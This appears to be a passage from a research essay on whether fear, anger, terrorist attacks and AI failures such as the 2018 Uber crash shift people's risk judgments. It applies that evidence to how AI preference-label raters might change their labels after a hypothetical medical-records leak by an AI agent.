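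*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, a meta-analysis from 2022, starts from the observation that results for fear, anger and happiness are mixed in both direction and size. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) also tries to explain why outcomes vary so much. Different emotions might have different effects, as the appraisal-tendency framework would suggest. The variation might also come from many small experiments on an effect close to zero, if striking results are easier to publish. Pooling the studies can't reliably separate these explanations, because the pool lacks the unpublished ones. A single very large experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, could separate them more reliably.

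### Seven thousand people and ten film clips

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 7,000 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and followed a detailed plan written beforehand. They used film clips to produce one of five states: calm; happiness; fear and anxiety; sadness; or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust. They used two clips for each state so that the result would not depend on one film. After watching a clip, participants made choices about risk that affected how much money they received. A control group made the same choices without seeing a clip, and another group watched the clips and rated their emotions but made no choices.

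Using a separate group to rate the emotions was sensible. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a paper on how people combine feelings from different sources, describes research in which people who had to name their current feeling thought about its cause and then gave it no weight in their next judgment. If the participants had rated their fear just before choosing, the rating might have removed the effect the researchers were looking for. But because the people who rated their emotions were not the people who took the risks, the experiment can't show whether the few who felt most afraid behaved differently.

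The clips strongly affected the emotions they targeted but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. People who had seen unpleasant clips took about as much risk as those who had seen pleasant ones, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen none. The researchers concluded that incidental emotions do not substantively affect risk preferences, at least in this setting.

A null result is informative only if the study could have found an effect, and a rough calculation suggests that this one could. If the 7,000 people were split about equally among the seven groups, each group had about 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.13 standard deviations. The meta-analysis on fear implies a gap of 0.45,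 more than three times as large. If fear from a film clip had an effect of that size on financial choices, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

The same calculation suggests how large an effect could go undetected in preference labels. Suppose that raters' leanings between two answers follow a bell curve. In the invented week of the leak, the share who preferred to send the patient list at once fell from 60 in 100 to 40, a shift of about half a standard deviation. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations would move an evenly divided pair from 50 in 100 to 55. So if incidental emotion influences labels no more than it influences gambles, it will not produce anything close to the 20-point change in the example, but it could tilt close calls by a few points without an experiment of this size reliably detecting it. A developer with tens of thousands of labels might detect a tilt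 that small, and a reward model might learn it.

Like Prolific's members, most raters work alone at a screen for pay, so the result is more relevant to labelling than experiments on students in a laboratory. *Revisiting the Emotion–Risk Interaction* (2021) also reports a null result, in five experiments with 4,559 participants on public support for war rather than on money. People supported a war less when it was likely to cause more casualties, as earlier studies had found. Inducing emotions did not change how much the casualties mattered to them, although researchers had often claimed that fear and anger do this.

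The film-clip experiment did not, however, test anger alone. One condition combined anger with sadness and disgust, and these emotions could have cancelled each other out if they have opposite effects on risk-taking. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against an effect of fear, but weaker evidence against an effect of anger.

Participants were also deciding how much of their own payment to risk, whereas a rater comparing two answers to the receptionist is deciding how much risk an assistant should take with other people's medical records, which is partly a moral question. There is no obvious reason why emotion should influence such judgments more than gambles, and the disgust research gives some reason to doubt that it does. But no experiment of comparable size appears to have tested how fear and anger affect judgments about safety.

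Films may also be a poor substitute for news. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, compared the two. They showed one group a tense scene from the horror film *The Shining* and another group real news reports about BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people who ate infected beef and caused a food scare in Britain in the 1990s. A control group watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. Everyone then wrote briefly about the clip and stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of each of two lottery tickets. One ticket had a 50% chance of paying £12, and the other had an unknown chance of paying £12.

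Both the film and the news changed what people would accept. The news had the stronger effect, and both effects were larger for the lottery with unknown odds. This makes carry-over harder to dismiss altogether, because raters see real news and seldom know the odds that an answer will cause harm. However, the effect appeared only in men, and the researchers found no reliable link between the emotions people reported after the news and the values they put on the lotteries. Something other than fear or anger may have carried over from the news reports. The writing task asked viewers how they felt about catching a similar disease, which could have made them think of hidden dangers. One laboratory experiment with an effect in half its participants cannot outweigh the larger null results, but it is a good reason to repeat the 2026 experiment with news instead of films.

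### When the emotion concerns the thing being judged

These null results do not contradict the November 2001 experiment, because it did not test carry-over. Its participants were afraid of terrorism or angry about it, and they were judging terrorism itself, so Small and colleagues classify the emotions as integral.

Researchers often study incidental emotion and assume that integral emotion works the same way, partly because frightening patients about their own treatment would be difficult and sometimes unethical. Ferrer and Ellis (2021) tested that assumption in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, which combined eight experiments with 5,336 participants. People went through the same procedure for inducing fear or anger, then judged either the threat it had concerned or a different one, so the emotion was equally strong in both cases and only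 its relevance varied.

Emotion about the threat itself (integral emotion) had a larger effect than emotion about something else (incidental emotion), even when both shifted judgments in the same direction. Anger about a threat made it seem more likely, while anger about something else made it seem less likely. Ferrer and Ellis call the evidence preliminary and warn against using experiments on incidental emotion to predict the effects of integral emotion. The warning also applies to null results, so the film-clip experiment gives no reason to expect that a rater's fear of leaks will leave their labels about leaks unchanged.

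The finding on anger conflicts with the 2001 experiment, in which anger about terrorism went with lower estimates of terrorism. That experiment had no neutral group, which may explain part of the conflict. Anger could have raised estimates, but by less than fear did, and a comparison between the two emotions would then make anger seem to lower them. This does not explain why people who were already angrier also gave lower estimates, so it is still unclear whether anger raises or lowers them. The effect of fear is more consistent, since fear raised estimates of terrorism in both national surveys and fearful people were more pessimistic about bad events in the replication.

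Anger may affect what people want done more than how much danger they see. *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025), an announcement from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a long-standing assumption that frightened people turn to strict rules and strong leaders, which earlier researchers had not checked by measuring emotion. In *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, Eadeh and Lambert attribute the change in political preferences after Islamist threats mainly to anger. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, likewise suggests that anger may play the larger part in countries where terrorism is rare. If this applies to preference labels, angry raters might mark down an answer for resembling the culprit's conduct even if they don't think another leak is likely.

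Eadeh and Lambert also describe the changes as narrow, and the 2001 survey contains a similar hint. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates of terrorism risks than people farther away, but not of the risks of flu, other violent crime or death in general. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.10, and it held for men but not women, and for adults but not teenagers. The higher estimates may also have been reasonable, since terrorists could well return to the same targets.

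Research on naming feelings also gives reason to expect a narrow effect. People tend to discount an emotion when they recognise that it comes from something irrelevant. A rater upset about a leak that has led the news for days knows why, and can set the feeling aside when comparing two drafts of a letter to a landlord. When the rater is judging a response to the receptionist's request, the fear seems relevant, so there is no such reason to set it aside.

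The post-incident effect that is still credible is therefore narrow. In the week of a leak, fear should make raters favour more cautious responses in comparisons that involve private records or messages sent to the wrong person, mainly where the choice was already close. Anger could strengthen or weaken that shift. Labels on poems, sums and letters to landlords should barely change, and if they change noticeably, a developer should first suspect changed instructions, different raters or tiredness.

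Even this narrower effect might come from information rather than emotion, since an incident also teaches raters about the risk, as the anthrax clip did in 2001. To separate the two, a developer could give some raters a dry summary of the leak and show others an interview, containing the same facts, with a patient whose diagnosis became public. If only the raters who saw the interview changed their labels, the information alone could not explain the change.

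## Surveys interrupted by attacks: how large the change is and how long it lasts

The November 2001 experiment on fear and anger began two months after the attacks, so it couldn't compare answers from before and after them. A few surveys can, because they were already under way when an attack happened, and some people answered the day before it while others answered the same questions the day after. These surveys resemble the week of the leak more closely than a laboratory experiment does, because the event is real and almost everyone hears of it within hours. They suggest that an attack quickly changes how much danger people see but changes their values much less. The change in perceived danger faded within about a month after two British attacks and was still present four months after a third.

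### Comparing people before and after

Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020) explain the method in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. Researchers take a survey that was under way when an unexpected event occurred. They treat people who answered before the event as the control group and people who answered after it as the treatment group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

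The estimate depends mainly on two assumptions. The first, excludability, is that the date of an interview affects the answers only through the event. This fails if something else happened at the same time, as when the 2016 attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, or if opinion was already drifting. The second, ignorability, is that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to what they would have answered without the event. Interviewers often find retired people at home in the first weeks and reach busy people only after several attempts, so the people interviewed before and after any given date may differ. In 18 of the 21 countries in one round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed later. People in the treatment group must also have heard of the event, which is a safe assumption for a bombing.

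Researchers can check these assumptions by comparing the two groups' ages and education, using only the days closest to the event, looking for an "effect" on an earlier date when nothing happened, or looking for a change in answers that the event should not affect. Muñoz and colleagues reviewed 44 published studies and found that 33 had compared the groups' characteristics, but only 13 had tested an unrelated question and only six had checked an earlier date.

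An example from Muñoz and colleagues shows why the checks matter. French respondents were 0.88 points more satisfied with their government, on a scale from 0 to 10, after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. But those who answered after the attack were also younger, better educated and harder to reach. When the researchers used only responses from within 20 days of the attack and reweighted the groups to match, the estimate rose to 1.07.

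The method still produces too many false positives. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, ran more than 42 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The usual calculations found an effect in more than 10% of these tests, when they are supposed to find one in at most 5%. A small effect from one survey is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a large effect that recurs after several attacks.

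A developer whose preference labels carry dates could make the same comparison in its own records. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, divide the possible error into four parts:

bias = demographic + temporal + anticipation + misreporting

If labels from before and after a leak differ, part of the difference may be demographic, if different raters worked in the two weeks, and part may be temporal, if something else changed, such as the mix of prompts. Anticipation matters little because raters don't know that a leak is coming. Misreporting would occur if raters began choosing the cautious answer because they thought the company now wanted it, whatever their own preference. Using the same raters in both weeks removes the demographic part, but Bertoli and colleagues warn that some may repeat their first answers.

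### Three attacks in Britain

Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2023), in *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, used a British internet survey that questioned about 1,300 people every month from 2004 to 2014. Respondents said whether the risk of terrorism to British citizens "these days" was better, the same or worse. Three deadly attacks happened while the survey was running. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's public transport. On 30 June 2007, two men drove a car filled with propane canisters at the doors of Glasgow airport, and one of them later died of his burns. On 22 May 2013, two men murdered an off-duty soldier, Lee Rigby, in a London street.

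In the 30 days before the attacks, about 52% of people said the risk had become worse, and in the first few days afterwards, more than 75% did. The researchers randomly shuffled the data 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced an effect this large. If opinions follow a bell curve, the rise is about 0.62 standard deviations, slightly more than the half a standard deviation in the hypothetical week of the leak. A real event can therefore change a judgment of danger by that much, although nobody has shown that the full change carries over into preference labels.

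Across the three attacks together, the effect was about as strong in the rest of the first month as in the first week. It then declined, but up to 120 days after the attacks people were still more likely to say that the risk had worsened. Negative feelings about terrorism followed a similar course, and anger rose more than fear in the first month.

The size of the change varied widely between the attacks included in the combined figure. Bove and colleagues also examined three foiled plots against aircraft, which the press covered widely. For each kind of event, the table shows how much more often people said afterwards than beforehand that the risk had worsened.

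| | First week | Rest of first month | Next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| London bombings, 2005 | Large rise | Larger still | About the same as in the first week |
| Glasgow airport, 2007, and Lee Rigby, 2013 | Large rise, similar to 2005 | Smaller | At or slightly above the earlier level |
| Foiled plots | About 40% smaller than after the deadly attacks | About a quarter as large as after the deadly attacks | Back to the earlier level |

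None of the three deadly attacks followed the average pattern, so "up to 120 days" is a poor forecast for any single event. The size of the rise in the first week didn't predict its duration either, because perceived risk initially rose by similar amounts after an attack that killed 52 people and one that killed a single person. Nussio, Böhmelt and Bove (2021) compared the answers of more than 80,000 Europeans before and after five Islamist attacks, and also found that attention to terrorism increased in every targeted country, regardless of the size of the attack. A developer who saw a jump in cautious labels in the first few days could not tell from its size how long it would last.

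News coverage may be a better guide. The appendix to *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?* counts relevant articles in British national newspapers. After the 2005 bombings there were 48 a day in the rest of the first month and six a day in the following three months. After the other two attacks there were five or six a day, and then less than one. Coverage and perceived risk thus faded together, but three attacks are too few to show whether the coverage kept people alarmed or the bombings were serious enough to sustain both. Another group's failed attempt to bomb London's transport on 21 July 2005 may also have renewed the alarm.

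The lasting change may have been partly a new belief about the risk. The question was whether the risk had become worse, so someone who concluded in July 2005 that Britain was now more dangerous could give the same answer in October without feeling alarmed.

### Mood recovers sooner than beliefs about risk

General well-being seems to recover much faster. *The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* (Turkoglu and Chadefaux, 2022) uses surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017 to compare answers given after successful attacks with answers given after failed ones, such as when a bomb did not explode. Terrorists choose their targets and dates, but whether an attack succeeds depends largely on luck, so this comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing countries with and without attacks.

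On the day after a successful attack, life satisfaction was about 0.25 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, more than half the drop associated with being unemployed. The difference remained statistically significant for 11 days. Each estimate averages over all the days since the attack, so the effect may have ended sooner. The comparison probably understates the full effect, since the foiled British plots alarmed people too.

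These 11 days are consistent with the 120 days in Britain because the surveys measured different things. People can feel as content with their lives as before and still believe that another attack is more likely. If raters behave the same way, a two-week pause might let their general mood recover but leave their beliefs about leaks unchanged. The large null results on incidental emotion suggest that mood has little influence on unrelated judgments, so the pause would remove the less important influence.

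### Why perceived risk changes more than values

Godefroidt (2023), in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, pooled 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility to other groups, 0.131 with conservative attitudes, and 0.090 with support for the nation and its leaders. These correlations are small, and the first two correspond to about seven points on a 0-to-100 scale of how warmly people feel towards a group or party.

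Even these averages may overstate the effect of an attack. Many of the studies only measured how worried people were about terrorism and compared this with their politics, and people who already favoured harsh policies may have worried more. In studies of exposure to a specific act of violence, the correlation was 0.072 with conservative attitudes and 0.044 with hostility to other groups, and the correlation with hostility may be zero.

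The best-known case, the 11 September attacks, is a misleading guide to the usual effect. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% on 10 September 2001 to 85% five days later. Nägel, Nivette and Czymara cite this rise in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, but they found no such general pattern after jihadist attacks in Europe. In Godefroidt's data, the correlation between terrorism and support for the nation and its leaders was 0.224 in studies of 11 September and 0.061 in the others.

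The political attitudes that do change considerably concern the threat directly. In *Wait and see?*, Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021) used another survey under way during the 2005 London bombings. It asked about measures such as tapping phones, banning demonstrations and detaining suspects without trial. In the first week, people were more afraid of terrorism and more accepting of military action, but no more willing to support these measures. Support for them rose by about 40% of a standard deviation over the rest of the month and stayed up until the survey ended in November. In the version published in 2023, Epifanio and colleagues describe the first week more cautiously, as one of "little change".

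The delay suggests that people did not immediately conclude from the new danger that the police should have more powers. Newspapers mostly described the bombings in the first week and discussed counter-terrorism policy more in the weeks after, so readers may have adopted arguments from that coverage. Epifanio and colleagues call this evidence only descriptive. They also found that graduates' views did not change at any point.

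The table puts these results on one scale. The last column gives the percentage who would agree after the shift if 50% had agreed before it.

| Judgment | Shift in standard deviations | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of terrorism has worsened, first days (Bove and colleagues) | 0.62 | 73% |
| Freedoms should be restricted, after the first week (Epifanio and colleagues) | 0.40 | 66% |
| Conservative attitudes, specific acts of violence (Godefroidt) | 0.14 | 56% |
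| Hostility to other groups, specific acts of violence (Godefroidt) | 0.09, may be zero | 54% |
| Other attitudes, such as environmental policy (Godefroidt) | 0.01, may be zero | 50% |

The rows come from different attacks and questions, so only the general order is informative. The first two rows are the most comparable because both include the 2005 bombings. In those rows, perceived risk rose within days, while support for restricting freedoms took more than a week to rise.

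One likely reason for this order is that an attack gives people evidence about danger but little about how much privacy or free speech is worth. Most people also know almost nothing about how often attacks occur, so a single event can change their estimate a great deal, whereas they have had years to form their political loyalties.

A change in perceived risk can nevertheless alter a preference label while the rater's values stay the same. Suppose that a rater comparing the two answers to the clinic receptionist prefers the one that checks the address first whenever

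p × h > c

where p is the chance that sending the list at once would cause a leak, h is how bad the leak would be, and c is the cost of the delay. The values are h and c, and p is a belief about the world. A rater who considers a leak 1,000 times as bad as the delay will send the list at once if the chance of a leak is one in 2,000, but will want the check if it is one in 500. News of a real leak could easily raise someone's estimate from the first figure to the second.

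Style labels involve no such probability, which is another reason to expect them to change little after a leak. Helpfulness labels fall between style and safety labels. If raters now see sending the list at once as dangerous, they may also call it less helpful, because a leak would not help the receptionist. A developer looking for a shift should therefore consider what could go wrong in each comparison, rather than check only those that the instructions describe as being about safety.

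The formula is a simplification, because an incident can also make the harm itself (h) seem worse, just as ice water made interrogation by cold seem worse to people judging it.

### Whether people get used to attacks

Raters are likely to hear about many AI incidents, so their reactions might weaken with repetition. Research on terrorism has found little evidence of this effect, though political scientists have often suggested it because some recent attacks seemed to have no effect on opinion. Researchers extended Godefroidt's data on Islamist attacks in Western democracies to 837 estimates. The reported effects shrank slightly from year to year after 2001, but the trend disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between attacks, countries and methods. For example, many of the early studies took place in the United States, where effects are larger. The number of earlier attacks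 also made little difference.

They then compared two attacks at London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, using answers from people who visited a voting-advice website just before or just after each one. Support for strict security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations in 2017 and by 0.12 to 0.13 in 2019. Support for stricter immigration policies rose by about half as much. Views on economic redistribution and the environment did not change. The slightly smaller effect in 2019 may reflect changes in the wording of some questions. These results also support the order in the table, because the same website measured attitudes more and less closely related to the threat.

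Raters may eventually get used to AI incidents. Terrorist attacks are still rare in Western countries, and people may react differently to something they read about every week.

### What the figures imply about waiting

The British results suggest that pausing collection for only a few days after an incident would be too short. Perceived risk was still raised after the first week in all three deadly attacks. A month would have been roughly enough in 2007 and 2013, but not in 2005. For attitudes to civil liberties, a one-week pause in July 2005 would have been worse than none, because it would have skipped the days when opinion had hardly changed and ended just as opinion began to shift. Something similar might happen with raters if a leak were followed two weeks later by a public argument about whether assistants should handle medical records at all.

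These figures don't show exactly how many days the change lasts. Bove and colleagues divided the four months into three periods and questioned different people in each, so their results do not show how quickly any one person's judgment recovered. Godefroidt found that exposure to attacks was less strongly correlated with hostility to other groups when people were asked about their attitudes at least a day later (0.062, compared with 0.143 without a delay). But this compares different studies, and the same comparison for conservative attitudes found no statistically significant difference.

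Survey answers that return to their earlier level may still be inaccurate. The 2005 bombings were the first attack of their kind in Britain, so people who still thought the country more dangerous four months later may have been right.

It is also unclear which of these events an AI incident most resembles. A leak of medical records kills nobody, so it seems closest to the foiled plots, which drew only brief reactions. Its effect on raters could last longer, though. Most people in Britain could go for days without thinking about terrorism once the newspapers stopped covering it, but raters spend their working hours judging what an AI system should do, and a request like the receptionist's could remind them of the leak long after the coverage ends.

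## Judging a machine after seeing it fail

An AI incident is more closely related to a rater's work than a terrorist attack is, because the system that failed resembles the one the rater is judging. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on a computer program when a human could do the job instead, and seeing the program make mistakes seems to be one cause. In the best-known experiments, people who had watched a forecasting program err often bet on a human forecaster, even though the program was more accurate. In newer experiments with AI systems, people react more mildly, and in some they change their minds too little. But opinion of self-driving cars fell sharply after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A failure is also evidence about the machine, so some change of opinion may be justified.

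### Betting against the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how successful past applicants had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group practised on 15 applicants and learned the right answers, a second saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

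The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between those who had seen both forecasters and those who had not seen the model. The gap was about 24 points when the choice was between the model and another person's forecasts. In two experiments on a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, it was about 13 and 16 points, even though the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

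Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one experiment the difference could have been chance. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing the human's larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

The second airline experiment, with 1,036 people, was a direct replication of the first. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it because some of their similar studies had given weaker results. They also asked people how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right. People who had seen neither forecaster expected 30.4, and people who had watched only the model expected 15.2. The true figure was 6.0, so watching the model fail made people's beliefs about it more accurate, even though it led them to make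 worse choices.

Lower expectations don't fully explain the choices. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would themselves, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters also chose the human.

This suggests that post-incident labels would shift towards answers that hand a decision back to a person, whether or not the person is more reliable. In the clinic example, answer B relies on the receptionist to confirm the doctor's address, and receptionists also get addresses wrong. If a leak lowers a rater's confidence in assistants but not in receptionists, the rater will overestimate how much safety the confirmation adds.

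### Milder reactions in newer experiments

People do not distrust algorithms in every setting. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This fits the forecasting experiments, where people who had not seen the model err were also more confident in it than in the human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion had nearly disappeared in the most recent years, but responses were still more negative in areas such as transport and public safety. MIT Sloan summarises another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does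 not call for personal treatment. Both analyses cover general attitudes to AI rather than reactions to a failure, though an incident that made AI seem less capable could presumably bring some of the aversion back.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

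These bids fell by $0.06, much less than the tool's record would justify. Taken at face value, that record makes the chance worth $0.45 after nine successes in ten and $0.25 after five in ten, a drop of $0.20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have kept bids low in every group. Errors on easy diagrams, which look more foolish, did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first error matters.

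*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that people were slow to change their minds. In the experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, they learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time. Their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes. This average covers both successes and failures, so it could hide a stronger response to failures.

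*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimates learning rates, which measure how far each outcome moves a person's trust. When an AI system sounded more confident than it should have, the rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. When it sounded less confident than it should have, the rate was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. People thus reacted more strongly to the more informative outcome, so a strong reaction to a confident machine's failure can be sensible learning.

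Some people may stop listening to an AI system. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at cases where a participant was almost certain of an answer, an AI system recommended the opposite, and the participant's belief barely changed. Participants adjusted their belief on the next task after 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of others. But these cases came mostly from people who seldom adjusted anyway, and the evidence was mixed once the analysis accounted for that.

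None of these errors hurt anyone. When an AI system acts immorally, people seem more ready to blame other systems too. The first of two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) had 720 participants. An immoral act by one assistant, whether a chatbot or a human, lowered their opinion of assistants of the same kind. Together, the two experiments indicated that people generalise more from one AI system to others than from one human to others. Biswas and colleagues found a milder carry-over between tasks. If someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the assistant's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on the next.

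Earlier research on fear and anger suggested that a leak would affect only labels about leaks. These results suggest that it could also lower a rater's opinion of assistants in general. That lower opinion may not change many preference labels, because both answers in a pair usually come from an assistant. It would matter most when one answer relies on the assistant's own judgment and the other defers to a person.

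### Before and after a fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of Americans' views of such cars that began about two weeks before the crash and ran until 30 April, with 1,409 responses. After the crash, people's general impression of the cars, their trust, their acceptance and their sense of safety all fell. The first three recovered in about a month, but the sense of safety was still lower than before the crash when the survey closed six weeks later. After terrorist attacks, too, perceived danger had lasted longer than the drop in general mood.

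Opinion polls found similar changes. The table combines Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) with surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, as reported in Korosec's Fortune article *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018).

| View of self-driving cars | Before the crash | After the crash |
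|---|---|---|
| Less safe than human drivers (Morning Consult) | 36% (January) | 50% (around 1 April) |
| Safer than human drivers (Morning Consult) | 33% (January) | 27% (around 1 April) |
| Too afraid to ride in one (Korosec) | 63% (December) | 73% (April) |

The polls are repeated cross-sections, in which a new sample of people answers the same question each time. Tapiro and colleagues also appear to have questioned different people before and after the crash. So none of these surveys can show how many people changed their minds, or whether the same people later changed them back.

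The crash was not the only influence on the polls either. A Tesla driver died on 23 March with Autopilot engaged, before Morning Consult's second poll. Fear was also changing quickly before the crash. AAA's figure fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December, a larger change than the rise after the crash. Comparing different pollsters is even riskier. Brookings found only 20% of people favourable to self-driving cars in 2018 and called this a drop from the 32% in Morning Consult's spring poll, but the unfavourable shares in the two surveys were almost identical, at 59% and 57%.

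Even so, the 14-point rise in the share of people who thought the cars less safe is well outside the polls' margins of error. Only 60% of people had heard anything about the Uber crash. If nobody else changed their view, the rise among those who had heard was about 23 points. It would have been somewhat smaller if news of the Tesla crash reached other people. The share who thought the cars safer fell by only six points, so on balance more than half of the rise came from people who had previously rated the cars as equally safe or given no view. This resembles the pattern expected in preference labels, where close calls should change most.

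Not every fatal crash had this effect. A Tesla driver had also died in May 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported surveys taken before and after the news. Awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 points, but interest in it fell by only about three. In *Uber's Fatal Crash*, Smith (2018) suggested that people might react differently to the Uber crash because few people use Autopilot, but almost everyone is a pedestrian. More people could picture themselves as the victim. But they had also learned of a danger that applied to them, so comparing the two crashes doesn't show whether the mental image or the information mattered more.

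People with first-hand experience of self-driving cars may have reacted less to the crash. Bike Pittsburgh, a cycling group in a city where Uber and other companies tested their cars, published *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019). About 60% of respondents said Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion of sharing the road with the cars, and 37% said it had worsened it. Many blamed Uber more than the technology. Respondents felt slightly safer around the cars than those in the group's survey two years earlier. Both surveys relied on volunteers, about half of those in the later one were members of the group, and people's memories of how their opinions changed are unreliable. Still, someone who has cycled past dozens of these cars has more evidence to weigh against one crash than someone who has only seen the news.

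### How much one failure should change

An incident affects judgment by showing how a system fails and by making one outcome easy to picture. In the Tempe crash, the details of the failure took time to emerge. According to the NTSB's official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable and relied on the human operator, who was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking.

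These details help someone predict when such a car will fail, but the full report appeared 20 months after the crash. Most people in the spring polls must have known that a self-driving car had killed a woman, but little about why. One respondent in Pittsburgh said the crash did not trouble them much at first, because human drivers kill people all the time. They became more critical when they learned that the car had detected the pedestrian and done nothing. Whatever emotion came with that change, the respondent had learned something about how the car failed.

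Even without an explanation, a failure tells people something about how often failures happen. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change their estimate. Biswas and colleagues used a simple version that treats a prior belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, n. After one new case, the estimated failure rate becomes

new rate = old rate + (outcome − old rate) / (n + 1)

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

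Suppose a rater believes that sending a patient list at once causes a leak one time in 2,000, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen 2,000 such requests and one leak. They then see the next request end in a leak. The new rate is

0.0005 + (1 − 0.0005) / 2,001 ≈ 0.0010

or about one in 1,000. A single failure justifies doubling the estimate. If the rater now says one in 500, they have reacted as though they had seen three leaks in three requests. If they say one in 100, they have reacted as though they had seen about 19 in a row.

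The difference between the justified update and the exaggerated one could change the label. A rater who considers a leak 1,000 times as bad as the delay would be indifferent between the answers after the justified update, but would clearly prefer answer B after the exaggerated one. Part of the shift towards answer B would come from learning, and the rest from overweighting the incident.

The size of a justified update depends on how firmly the rater held the original belief. If that belief rested on the equivalent of only 665 requests, one leak would justify the whole increase to one in 500. Many raters will have had little basis for their first estimate, so a large change doesn't prove that they overreacted. Biswas and colleagues measured how firmly people held their beliefs by asking them in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. A developer could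 ask raters the same thing in a calm week, although calm people may mispredict their own reactions.

A news story also differs from a randomly chosen case, because journalists report the request that went wrong and not the thousands that went well. If the hospital group's agent had handled 2,000 similar requests and leaked once, it failed as often as the rater expected, and the estimate should stay at one in 2,000. If it had handled 100,000, the estimate should fall to about one in 51,000, assuming no other leaks went unnoticed. A rater who hears only about the leak can't make this correction, because they don't know how many requests the agent handled.

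Smith had a similar difficulty with the Uber crash. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and automated cars had driven far less than that, so Smith wrote that one death was weak statistical evidence but was not reassuring. If the cars had driven 10 million miles and were as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death would have been about 10%. The crash was therefore a reason to think somewhat worse of the cars, but it could not show how dangerous they were.

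The leak also involved another company's agent. If the rater sees a 30% chance that the two systems share the fault, the justified estimate after one observed leak is about one in 1,540, much closer to the original one in 2,000. People who judge every AI system by the actions of one will probably skip this adjustment.

### When the shaken rater knows more

The calculation assumes that the rater had already thought of the failure. Many calm raters will not have, and being calm doesn't help them look for a failure they haven't thought of. A rater who has read about the leak may overestimate the probability of such a leak, but at least considers it.

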